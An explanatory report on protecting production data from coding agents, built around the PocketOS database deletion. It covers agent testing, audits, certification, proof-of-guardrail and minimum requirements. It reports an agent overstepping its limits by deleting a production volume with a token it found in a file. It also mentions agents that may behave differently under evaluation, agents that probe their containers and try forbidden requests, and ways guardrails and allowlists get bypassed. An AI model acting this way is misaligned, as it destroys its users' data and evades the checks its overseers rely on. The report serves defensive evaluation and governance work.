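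A customer should also test the agent with the settings its own developers use, because a test on a freshly installed agent would miss the risk those settings add. Zhu and colleagues gave coding agents tasks containing planted attacks and found that turning on automatic approval raised the share of successful attacks from 29% to 96%. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

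### Checking that the agent can still work

An agent that refuses every task will pass any safety test. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 trials after they marked its project folder as untrusted. The customer should therefore give the agent some ordinary tasks under the same restrictions and count how many it completes.

Some restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness far more than others. In the same study, read-only modes lowered the agents' score on legitimate work by 34 percentage points, because many tasks required changing files. Command allowlists lowered it by only 1.5 points and cut the success rate of attacks by 48 points. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 models, each with a coding agent, under strict limits on network access, files and system privileges. Every model's score fell, by between 7 and 18 points, and the cost per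 task rose by between 16% and 167%. Removing one token's permission to delete a database is a much smaller restriction and should have a much smaller effect. If restrictions make the agent useless, developers will probably find a way around them.

### Questions to ask before buying

Public documentation often won't settle what a product does. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten kinds of security feature in 40 coding agents, using documentation and, where available, source code. They could not determine the status of 53% of the features in closed-source products, compared with 16% in open-source ones. A buyer of a closed product will often have to ask, and the useful answers are ones that the buyer can check:

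| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Can a customer create a token that cannot delete data? | A trial account where that token's deletion request fails and its permitted requests succeed |
| Which safeguards are on by default? | The settings of a new installation on the plan the customer would buy, with the version and date |
| Does the product record refused actions? | The log entry for a refusal that the customer caused, showing the time, the credential and what refused it |
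| How quickly can the customer recover lost data? | A timed restore from a routine backup |
| How often does the classifier miss a dangerous action? | The number of trials and failures, how the vendor chose the cases, and the version tested |

Asking whether a feature is on by default is worthwhile even when the feature clearly exists. Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 features, of which 109 were off until the user turned them on. Users could turn off 64 of the 96 that were on by default.

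A log of refused actions is valuable because it may be the only sign that an agent has tried to delete something. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend prioritizing the review of incidents in which a guardrail was triggered or a person denied an action. They also recommend denying agents write access to logs, since an agent with that access might erase the evidence.

The customer should time the restore from when someone reports the loss until the application works again, so that the result includes any wait for the provider's support staff. The customer should use a backup from the normal schedule, because one made for the test would not show whether scheduled backups had stopped. Counting the missing bookings afterwards shows how much work a real loss would cause. This test would have shown PocketOS that the newest backup it could restore was three months old.

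A vendor's written answer is also just a claim, and it is worth little unless it also appears in the contract or the documentation.

### Why results go out of date

Railway's MCP server had seven tools when Railway (2026) announced it on 17 April. De Arkland wrote on the company's blog that the plan was to reduce that number. By early December the server had about 60 tools. It now has a tool specifically for deleting a backup, which a customer who checked the list in April would not have found.

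Vendors also change their defaults. According to its *Run Modes* page, Cursor stopped offering new users the "Ask Every Time" mode on 22 May 2026 and made Auto-review the recommended default a week later. In October 2025, a user complained in the forum post *Dangerous change in last update!* that the agent had run "git commit", which saves changes to the project's history, even though the command was not on the user's allowlist. Someone replied that a recently introduced sandbox feature had bypassed the list.

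*Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, another user's report of the same problem, describes a test that takes about a minute. The user left the allowlist empty, turned on the sandbox mode and asked the agent to run "echo hello", a command that only prints a word. The agent ran it without asking for approval. A company could repeat this test after every update. It could also write a script that sends the deletion requests to the disposable copy each night and alerts someone if one succeeds.

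Customers should also watch for changes in a vendor's documentation. In July 2026, Cursor's page on run modes included the heading "Auto-review is not a security boundary". By late November, Cursor had removed the heading but kept the warning that the classifier can make mistakes. A customer who relies on a statement should save a dated copy.

Sometimes the model changes without any apparent change to the product. Dhuri found that Codex had run a different model from the one planned for the study, and that Gemini CLI had recorded two model names within a single step 62 times. Published comparisons go out of date quickly for similar reasons. Anthropic warned in a footnote to its August comparison of Claude Code with Codex that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before, which could change the results.

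### Whether agents behave differently in tests

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. An agent that recognised the disposable copy as a test might be more careful there than in production. They also consider current evaluation methods weak, because small changes in wording can alter the results and the tests only partly capture real conditions.

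Realistic names and data make a test harder to recognise, but an agent may still find clues. In three of Dhuri's runs, an agent listed the programs running in its container, which revealed that a gate was in place. In two of the three, the agent also attempted a forbidden request, so knowing about the gate did not reliably make it more careful. This problem mainly affects tests of the model's behaviour. A server that refuses tokens without the right permission will do so whether or not the agent knows it is being tested.

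### Contract terms that would help

Some contracts discourage testing. Anysphere's terms make users who turn on automatic execution solely responsible for safeguards and testing, yet forbid them to probe the service. Deleting made-up bookings from the customer's own database is probably ordinary use, but trying to hijack the agent or fool its classifier is closer to what the terms prohibit. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service*, which cover the coding agent Devin, let the company suspend a customer whose use it reasonably considers a security risk, and it could see a hijacking test as one.

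A contractual right to test would remove this uncertainty. It could allow the customer to attack its own test accounts with agreed methods, and protect the customer from suspension if it announces the test in advance. Vendors need some limits, because they can't easily tell a test from a real attack and one customer's test might disrupt others. Railway's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws, allows participants to test only with their own accounts, forbids them from trying to overload the service, and requires consent before they publish a vulnerability. The first two rules are reasonable for customers as well, but the third would stop a customer from promptly warning others about a safeguard that doesn't work.

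A second useful term requires the vendor to announce changes to defaults, permissions and the tools an agent can call early enough for the customer to repeat the tests. Anthropic promised to email administrators on its Enterprise plan before making its classifier the default for their organisations. Customers on cheaper plans got a notice inside the product, even on the Team plan, where administrators can set the default themselves.

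Published recovery times would help most after a deletion. A useful commitment would state how soon the provider will restore the data, how old the restored copy may be, and whether the commitment covers deletion by the customer's own agent. Without that coverage, a provider could promise fast recovery from hardware failures and owe nothing to a company in PocketOS's position.

A small company can rarely negotiate any of this, and may have nobody with time to run hundreds of trials. It benefits more from terms that a vendor offers to every customer, and from outside audits if they test the right things. It can still use each of its tokens to send one deletion request to a spare database, and it can restore one backup. These tests need no special contract and take a developer perhaps an afternoon.

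## Certificates, outside assessors and cryptographic proof

A company with no time to test a vendor's product usually asks for evidence from someone who has already examined it. In the United States, this is most often a SOC 2 report.

### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on the controls that a service company, such as a database host, uses to protect its customers' data. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for the work. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the institute, explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that only a licensed accountant may sign a SOC 2 report, and that the report is not a certification. Two companies that both advertise one may have very different controls.

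The company first describes its system, lists its controls and decides which of five subjects the report will cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The accountant then designs tests, inspects the evidence and records a result for each control. In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. The company pays for the examination and gives the report to customers who ask for it.

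Suppose a database host lists the control "only authorised users can change production data". The accountant might check that a manager approved access for each of a sample of 25 employees, and that the host removed access for people who left. Those checks could all pass even if the host's API accepted a deletion from any customer's token. PocketOS's token was valid, so an accountant testing whether Railway's servers rejected unauthorised requests would have found nothing wrong with the request that deleted the database.

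SOC 2 reports also usually list what customers must do themselves for the host's controls to work, such as keeping passwords safe. Under that division, the customer is responsible if an agent finds a token on a developer's laptop, and the host's accountant does not examine the laptop.

A host could list a more useful control, such as "we keep deleted volumes for 48 hours", and have the accountant test it by deleting a volume. A buyer should therefore read the list of controls and tests and ignore the badge on the vendor's website. The dates also matter, because a report on the year to March 2026 would not cover Railway's current MCP server, which the company announced in April.

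### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. The organisation has to assess risks, consider how its AI might affect people, decide how to address both and keep reviewing the results. Here too, the organisation pays the certification body that audits it. If satisfied, that body issues a certificate, usually valid for three years with annual checks.

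In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, Rajiv Dattani, co-founder of a company that certifies AI agents, and an auditor from the firm Schellman describe ISO/IEC 42001 as a governance framework, in contrast to technical testing. They are promoting an alternative, but the description is fair. An auditor would want to see that an agent vendor had identified the deletion of customer data as a risk, chosen a response and put someone in charge of it. A vendor that responded only with an instruction to the model and a warning in the documentation could still get the certificate, and its agent could still delete a database. The certificate does make it more likely that someone at the vendor has thought about the problem.

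### The allegations against Delve

A SOC 2 report is worthless if the accountant didn't do the tests. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that accountants hadn't done the tests for hundreds of reports prepared through Delve, a start-up that sells software for getting through SOC 2 and similar audits. Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

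DeepDelver (2026) claims to work for a former client of the company Delve. The central allegation in *Delve* is that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without checking. The evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet that led to 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts. The same sentence about scanning devices appears in 493 of the reports. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own business.

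The test results are more suspicious than the shared sentences. DeepDelver found that all 259 leaked Type II reports recorded no security incidents, no significant changes in staff roles and no departing customers during the audit period, so the auditor could not test the related controls. The conclusion about incidents was missing the same word in every report.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies all of this. Delve says it does not conduct audits or issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. It says overlapping language is normal because many clients adopt the same standard set of controls, and it describes the pre-filled board minutes and forms on its platform as templates for clients to edit.

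Standard controls would explain why the reports describe the same safeguards, but not why they record the same events. If each of the 259 companies had independently had a 99% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, the chance that none of them lost any would be 0.99^259, or about 7%. With a 90% chance for each company, it would be less than one in a hundred billion. Delve's better defence is that many of the files were drafts, which an auditor could have corrected before signing. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final reports that clients had published and found that only the auditor's signature differed. That is damaging if accurate, but the comparison covered far fewer than all 494.

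On 3 April Delve's founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". The Tech reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had by then dropped the company from its directory. Infinity Compliance quotes a later statement in which Delve said, "We have never signed an audit report." But according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a TechCrunch article of 4 April, Delve was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering clients free repeat audits, and co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Kaushik admitted only to poor quality, which is much less serious than the fabrication that DeepDelver alleges.

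A lawsuit over a data breach at the company Mercor names Delve among the defendants, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if they are true, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect any real testing.

The AICPA has tightened its checks on accountants. Firms that do SOC 2 work undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of it. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert in which the AICPA warned reviewers that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers who suspect a problem may compare several files, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards.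 A buyer can make a simpler comparison by asking another customer of the same audit firm for its report.

Pawlicki says most SOC 2 reports come from credible firms. She speaks for the accountants' own institute, but nobody has published evidence that the problem extends to most of the profession.

### When the assessed company pays

A company that needs a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate chooses and pays its assessor. It usually wants the process to be quick, cheap and successful, and an assessor who finds too many problems may lose the client. DeepDelver says that Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 and included a second certification and a penetration test when the customer was also considering a competitor. That price leaves little money for an accountant to examine anything closely.

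The best-known measurement of what this incentive can do comes from the market for website privacy seals. In the 2000s, websites paid organisations such as TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for a seal to show visitors. TRUSTe relied mainly on the sites' self-assessments. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites, with and without seals, using data from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs it offered on a virtual computer to look for spyware. The paper made the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal with stricter entry requirements.

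| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

The sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the rest. TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated sites, which have more ways to fail a test, so Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant.

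A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this and saw the seal should have raised her estimate of the chance that the site was untrustworthy from 2.5% to 5.4%. Economists call this adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and the seal was easy to get.

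TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study in a September blog post, writing that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. But rejecting 12% of applicants doesn't help much if the applicants are generally untrustworthy. Edelman also reported that TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years, and that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require any change from a member.

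Other objections to the study are fairer. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor marked sites down for things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. The figures therefore show that TRUSTe's rules had little to do with what worried visitors, not that its members broke those rules. A buyer who takes a SOC 2 report as protection against a runaway agent makes the same mistake as visitors who trusted TRUSTe's seal.

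Edelman's explanation in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* is that certifiers earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. Quality also slipped as TRUSTe grew, and later members in effect benefited from the reputation of the respectable early ones. None of the 28 sites that had its seal in January 1998 later turned out to be untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 that had it in January 2006.

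BBBOnLine's record looks better, though three bad sites out of 287 are too few to be sure that its seal was informative. Its stricter checks were also slow. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants and eventually stopped accepting new ones. This is a discouraging precedent for careful certification of AI agents, because applicants who can choose a certifier will often choose a quick one.

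Accountants have more to lose than TRUSTe had. They need a licence, their peers review their work, and signing a fraudulent report can break state law. TRUSTe, by contrast, told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications at all. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes and publishing the complaints they receive, either of which would give them a reason to refuse an applicant.

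### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard specifically for AI agents. The company AIUC, which Dattani co-founded, released it in mid-2025. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, counts more than 50 safeguards in six areas and describes a certificate that lasts a year, with outside testing every quarter. One requirement, D003, is to restrict unsafe tool calls, which is relevant to a company worried about its database.

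According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC first helps the applicant fix whatever is missing, then tests the agent with realistic hostile scenarios, including prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. An independent audit follows. BSI, the British standards body, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it audits the applicant's governance, policies and operational controls. The security company Mindgard says in *AIUC-1 Explained* that there are over 5,000 test scenarios and that AIUC updates them quarterly.

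For a customer, this is much better evidence than a SOC 2 report because somebody has tried to make the agent misbehave. Its strength depends on what the 5,000 scenarios test. If they were independent and all concerned destructive operations, an agent that passed every one would probably have a failure rate below 0.06%. But the scenarios also cover made-up facts and harmful language. If only a tenth of them concerned destructive tool calls, the bound would be about 0.6%. A buyer should ask for the number of relevant scenarios and the number of failures, since the certificate includes neither.

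The tests also can't cover credentials that AIUC has never seen. An agent might use its own deletion tool correctly in every scenario and still send a raw request to Railway with a token it found on a customer's laptop. AIUC could test for that, and after PocketOS it would be an obvious scenario to add. But a pass would only be evidence of how the agent behaves, and wouldn't show which requests a particular customer's database host refuses.

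AIUC's role deserves some suspicion because the company writes the standard, helps applicants meet it and then tests whether they have. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a site about software quality, cautions that the scheme is a commercial initiative driven by a single small company. The independent audit helps, but BSI's part of it covers policies and operational controls, so AIUC still evaluates the technical tests.

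AIUC uses insurance to discourage lenient testing. The podcast with Dattani describes a link to insurers at Lloyd's of London, which is supposed to give the tester "skin in the game". If an insured agent causes a loss, the insurers pay, so lenient testing can cost them money. This resembles Edelman's proposal to make certifiers liable, and it is the most promising part of the scheme, but it works only for losses the policy covers. Before relying on it, a company like PocketOS would need to know whether the policy pays for a customer's lost bookings, and whether it still pays when the customer left the token unsecured.

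Little public information is available about how widely AIUC-1 has been adopted. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page that sells preparation for the tests, reports that UiPath, a maker of automation software, earned the certificate on 9 March 2026. Resilient Cyber lists Salesforce, JP Morgan, MongoDB, Oracle and Databricks as members of the consortium, but membership doesn't mean that a company's agents have passed the tests.

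### Proof-of-guardrail

Certificates concern the past, and a customer who uses an agent on someone else's server cannot see whether the advertised guardrail ran on the answer she received or whether the developer quietly switched it off to save money. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to prove that it ran, without an auditor and without the developer revealing how the agent works, in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*.

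The method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose hardware keeps the program inside separate from everything else on the machine. It also uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data changes the fingerprint. The proof works like this:

1. The developer places a public guardrail in a wrapper program, which handles everything that goes into and comes out of the agent. The wrapper can handle the agent's tool calls as well.
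2. The protected area loads the wrapper, and the hardware records a hash of its code.
3. The developer loads the agent, which stays secret. The hash does not cover it.
4. A user sends a request, x, and the agent produces a response, r, under the guardrail's control. The wrapper computes a hash of x and r together.
5. The hardware signs a record containing both hashes, and the user receives it with the response.
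6. The user computes the hash of the public wrapper code herself and compares it with the one in the record. She does the same for x and r, then checks the signature against a certificate published by the hardware's provider.

The first hash would not match if the developer had changed the guardrail, and the second would not match if the developer had altered the response afterwards. Jin and colleagues ran 210 simulations of these changes and of tampering with the signed record, and the user's check caught every case.

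Jin and colleagues built the system on Amazon's cloud for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as the model. Running inside the protected area slowed the agent and its guardrails by 25% to 38%, and they reported an average of 34%. Signing a record took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about five milliseconds. The developer pays for the server, which costs $0.192 an hour, or roughly $140 a month. That is about 18 times the price of a small ordinary server that could run the same agent for $7.50 a month. The extra cost might matter to a hobbyist, though hardly to a business.

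Jin and colleagues warn that the proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". It proves that a guardrail ran, but the guardrail may be poor. Llama Guard 3, one of the two they tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their sample, and the proof would have been just as valid for the content it missed. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can also study it and design an agent that gets past it. If the agent can run arbitrary commands inside the protected area, it might bypass the guardrail entirely. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only prompts, with no code of their own, though a coding agent could hardly work under that restriction.

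The user also has to trust Amazon, which provides the hardware in this case, and any outside service that the wrapper calls. This requires less faith than trusting an unknown developer, particularly for a customer that already keeps its data with Amazon.

For a database, timing is the bigger problem, because the user receives the proof with the response, after the agent has made its tool calls. If PocketOS's agent had run under such a system with a weak guardrail, it could still have deleted the database, and Crane would have received a valid proof that the guardrail ran. The proof would prevent damage only if the database host required it before carrying out a request. The Coalition for Secure AI's proposal to tie an agent's identity to a signature of its code, checked at every critical operation, would be a step toward this. Jin and colleagues did not test such an arrangement. It would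 be easier for a host to start by offering tokens that can't delete anything.

### Embedded assessors

Two AI developers have recently given outsiders internal access to examine them. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

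OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The right to publish matters because it stops the developer from simply withholding a bad result. Most SOC 2 reports, by comparison, go only to customers who ask.

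Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. The comparison is somewhat generous, because bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Money probably creates less of a conflict of interest than in the other schemes, at least for METR, which in the past has accepted free access to models and computing credits from AI companies but no fees for its evaluations. An assessor that depends on a developer for access still has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

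People with this kind of access could answer questions that no customer can. For example, Anthropic's first test of its Claude Code classifier used 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. An assessor inside the company could check how Anthropic chose those cases and whether they resemble what happens in practice. METR and Anthropic will decide whether METR looks at that.

The assessors examine the developers' models and safeguards but do not test any customer's deployment. In the PocketOS case, six examiners at Anthropic could have studied the model but would not have seen Anysphere's harness, Railway's API or the token in PocketOS's files.

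## The proposed minimum requirements, one by one

A minimum requirement is a control that must be in place before an agent can access a production system. Crane ended his account of the PocketOS deletion with five such requirements for any vendor that connects agents to APIs that can destroy data. He wanted confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited by operation, environment and resource, backups stored apart from the data, published recovery commitments, and enforcement outside the system prompt. The voluntary May 2026 guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors makes more than a hundred recommendations. Those most relevant to a company like PocketOS concern a distinct identity for each agent, short-lived credentials, a permission check at every action, logging and reversibility.

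Few of these demands are precise enough to test. "Reversibility", for example, doesn't specify who can reverse what, or for how long. Each requirement should be worded so that a particular company could fail it, and customers should know which accidents it would prevent. PocketOS lost its data when an agent deleted a volume through Railway's API. Companies also lose data when someone with a valid database login deletes the contents but not the volume, which safeguards against volume deletion often don't prevent.

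### The DROP case

In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer posting as docrocket-mad asked for help 20 minutes after losing a business's bookings, customer details and financial records. DROP SCHEMA deletes a named group of tables, and CASCADE extends the deletion to everything that depends on it. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, but an agent with the same login could have sent the same command.

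The customer had read Abdelwahab's account of the PocketOS recovery and asked Railway to check its off-site disaster backups. In the reply that the forum displays as the solution, the writer, possibly another user, said the two cases differed. PocketOS's agent had called a Railway operation that deleted the volume. This customer's volume was intact, and the database had carried out a valid command from its owner. Railway could not reverse individual database commands unless the customer had set up backups beforehand.

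The undo period for volumes can't help here because nobody has deleted a volume. On Railway's side, a database program has only written to its disk, as it normally does. The reply is less convincing about the disaster backups. An off-site copy of the disk from the previous night would have contained the missing tables however they were removed, and the reply doesn't explain why Railway couldn't use one.

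A similar loss followed on 8 August. In *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore*, jguilhermesl (2026) reported that the database tool Prisma had emptied every business table because someone gave it the production database's address instead of a scratch copy's. Claude Opus 5 had made the same mistake with a personal website in July. Railway's automated reply to jguilhermesl was "We don't recover data lost to user-initiated actions." PocketOS's loss was user-initiated in much the same sense, since the request came with the customer's own token. Railway recovered that data, but other customers should not count on the same treatment.

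### Confirmation an agent cannot complete

> The infrastructure provider does not permanently delete production data until a person approves that particular deletion through a channel the agent cannot use.

Crane suggested typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. Typing the name doesn't meet his own requirement, because an agent can look up the name and type it. Email doesn't meet it either if the agent can read the inbox. According to Railway's documentation, its command-line program asks for confirmation before deleting a volume, but anyone can skip this by adding "--yes" to the command. The program also accepts a two-factor code, usually a short number from a phone app. An agent on a laptop normally can't obtain one, so the code would meet the requirement if Railway's servers required it for every permanent deletion, however the deletion was requested.

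A related command, which deletes single files from a volume, will not run for AI agents at all. The documentation doesn't describe how the program detects an agent. This check runs on the developer's computer, so it would not have stopped PocketOS's agent, which sent its request straight to the API.

The requirement for human approval covers only the permanent deletion of production data. Providers worry most about its effect on automated scripts, as Abdelwahab did in defending Railway's API, but a script that removes a temporary copy of a website overnight could still run without approval. A company that permanently deletes a production database perhaps twice a year can have a person approve each deletion.

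Approval fatigue is a more serious problem in general. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, compares it to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one. Users of Claude Code already approve nearly all of its requests. This is a good reason not to ask about every command, but a weak objection to asking twice a year, if each request names the database and warns that the deletion is permanent.

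The requirement would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if whoever received the message had read it. It would not stop a DROP command, because the command goes to the database and never reaches the part of Railway that could ask for approval.

### Tokens limited by operation, environment and resource

> The provider lets a customer create a token that permits only chosen operations on named resources in one environment. The provider's servers refuse any other request made with that token.

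To test this, a customer creates a token for managing domains and tries to use it to delete a spare volume. The deletion should fail, and a change to a domain should succeed. Railway can return a refusal with status code 200, which normally means success, so a script that checked only the code would record the refusal as a successful deletion. The tester also has to check the reply's list of errors, where "Not Authorized" appears in such cases, according to Railway's API documentation.

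Limits by operation are feasible, because another cloud company, DigitalOcean, already offers them. Its *Scopes for API Tokens* lists permissions that mostly cover one action on one type of resource, and customers can also choose a read-only token. These permissions do not distinguish one database from another, so a token that can delete test databases could presumably delete the live one too. Railway's project tokens, by contrast, are limited to one environment but not to particular operations.

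Old tokens are harder to fix than new ones. In February 2025 DigitalOcean (2025) announced that it would close a gap in how its API checked tokens, and warned customers that they might have to replace theirs. By April it had backed down and decided that tokens created before the fix would keep their existing access, while only new ones would need every relevant permission. This avoided breaking customers' scripts, but such an exemption also preserves the access of forgotten tokens in old files, like the one PocketOS's agent found. A provider could instead set an expiry date for old tokens and warn their owners several times beforehand.

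*Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker broke into Railway's systems in October 2026 and how Railway then cancelled every user's tokens at once. That would have been a good time to limit tokens by operation, since customers had to create new ones anyway, but Railway's documentation still lists the same three ordinary types.

A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, unless the agent had then found a stronger one. NIST warns that agents may do this with credentials that people forgot to remove, so the customer also has to delete old tokens.

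Railway's tokens don't control whether an agent can run a DROP, because the database checks its own passwords. The equivalent protection is to give the agent a separate database user. In Postgres, the database in the DROP case, an ordinary user cannot drop a table that belongs to someone else, even with permission to read and change its rows. An agent with permission to delete rows could still empty the table, so the customer should also withhold that permission if the agent's work doesn't require it.

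Developers may object that coding agents often have to change a database's structure, which sometimes requires DROP. The agent can write the change without running it, and a deployment system with its own login can apply it after a person has read it.

### Backups stored apart from the data

> A backup no more than 24 hours old survives anything the agent's credentials can do, including deleting the volume, the project and the other backups.

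Railway's ordinary backups don't meet this requirement, because wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Railway says customers can restore these backups only into the same project and environment. To meet the requirement, customers have to export their own copies, which Railway leaves to them.

Even the recommended export needs testing. In its backup guide, Railway promises a copy that survives anything that happens to the project, but it tells the customer to create the storage for that copy inside the project. It also mentions storage outside Railway, which is safer. A customer who prefers Railway's storage can test this by deleting a disposable project and checking whether the copy survives.

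Cost is a weak objection for most small companies. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month for this storage, so 30 daily copies of 10 gigabytes each would cost $4.50 a month, plus an upload charge. At two terabytes a copy, the same schedule would cost about $900 a month, and a company with that much data would probably keep fewer full copies. Extra copies also give thieves more places to find customers' data. A company can reduce that risk by encrypting the copies and keeping the key where the agent can't reach it.

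Separate backups would have limited PocketOS's loss to a day of bookings, though they would not have prevented the deletion. They also limit the loss after a DROP command, provided the company keeps several days of copies. If each backup overwrote the last, the first one after the DROP would replace the good copy with an empty one.

### Published recovery commitments

> For each cause of data loss it covers, the provider publishes how long a restore takes and how old the restored data may be. It also lists the causes it does not cover.

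Engineers call these two figures the recovery time and the recovery point. Railway advises customers to measure both by restoring a backup into a scratch database and recording how long the restore took and how old the backup was. A provider could do the same with its own disaster backups and publish the results.

The requirement would not have prevented either loss. It is useful because customers learn beforehand what the provider won't do. docrocket-mad complained that Railway's article on PocketOS arguably implied more protection than existed, and asked for documentation stating clearly that DROP commands are excluded.

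A small provider that can't afford to guarantee recovery from its customers' mistakes can still meet this requirement, because "we do not recover data after a DROP" satisfies the wording. The only drawback for the provider is the embarrassment of publishing it, and a customer who reads it will know to set up other protection. A commitment with compensation would be worth more, but a provider would have to charge for it.

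### Enforcement outside the system prompt

> A tester deletes every safety instruction from the prompt and writes the model's output by hand, and the forbidden operation still fails.

Crane wanted enforcement in the API gateway, the token system and the code that carries out deletions, all of which belong to the infrastructure provider. For Railway, his fifth demand therefore adds little to the ones about confirmation and tokens. It adds more for the agent vendor, which controls the harness and the sandbox. A sandbox that blocked connections to Railway's API would have stopped the PocketOS deletion even if the agent had read the token.

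The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a sceptical article about the incident, objects that users turn such protections off. According to the article, Cursor requires human approval for every action by other companies' tools until the user puts those tools on an allowlist. The article counts PocketOS among the users who do this, but PocketOS's agent did not use Railway's MCP tools, and Crane has not published the agent's settings. The general point is right, since many Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. This is a reason to let only an administrator turn the protection off, and to put a second limit on the provider's servers, where no laptop setting can remove it.

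A sandbox is less useful against a DROP command. An agent that works on a database needs a connection to it, and the sandbox can't easily distinguish harmless commands from destructive ones sent over that connection. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, an article on Prisma's blog, argues that accidents of this kind are failures of tools rather than of agents. That fairly describes both Prisma accidents, in which the tool emptied a live database because of one wrong address. But a safer version of Prisma would protect only customers whose agents use it, and an agent with the database password can also send DROP directly. The database user's permissions apply whether the agent uses Prisma or connects directly.

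### A distinct identity for each agent

> Each agent has its own credentials, and the provider's records distinguish its actions from those of the person it works for.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend building each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. They also recommend keeping a register of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't on it. A tester can have an agent and its user each rename a spare service, then check whether the log records the two changes under different names. The tester should also disable the agent and confirm that the user can keep working.

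Many coding agents would fail the separate identity requirement because they run on a developer's laptop under the developer's own account. NIST expects these local agents to remain in use because they are convenient, even though they can impersonate the user and have all of the user's access. A two-person company is unlikely to set up accounts and certificates for every agent it tries. Agent vendors and infrastructure providers could help by automatically creating a separate identity when a customer connects an agent.

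A separate identity alone would not have prevented either loss. PocketOS's agent used a token it found in a file, so Railway would have recorded the token's owner whatever identity the agent had. But without a separate identity, a customer can't give an agent less access than the developer who runs it has, and several of the other requirements depend on limiting access this way.

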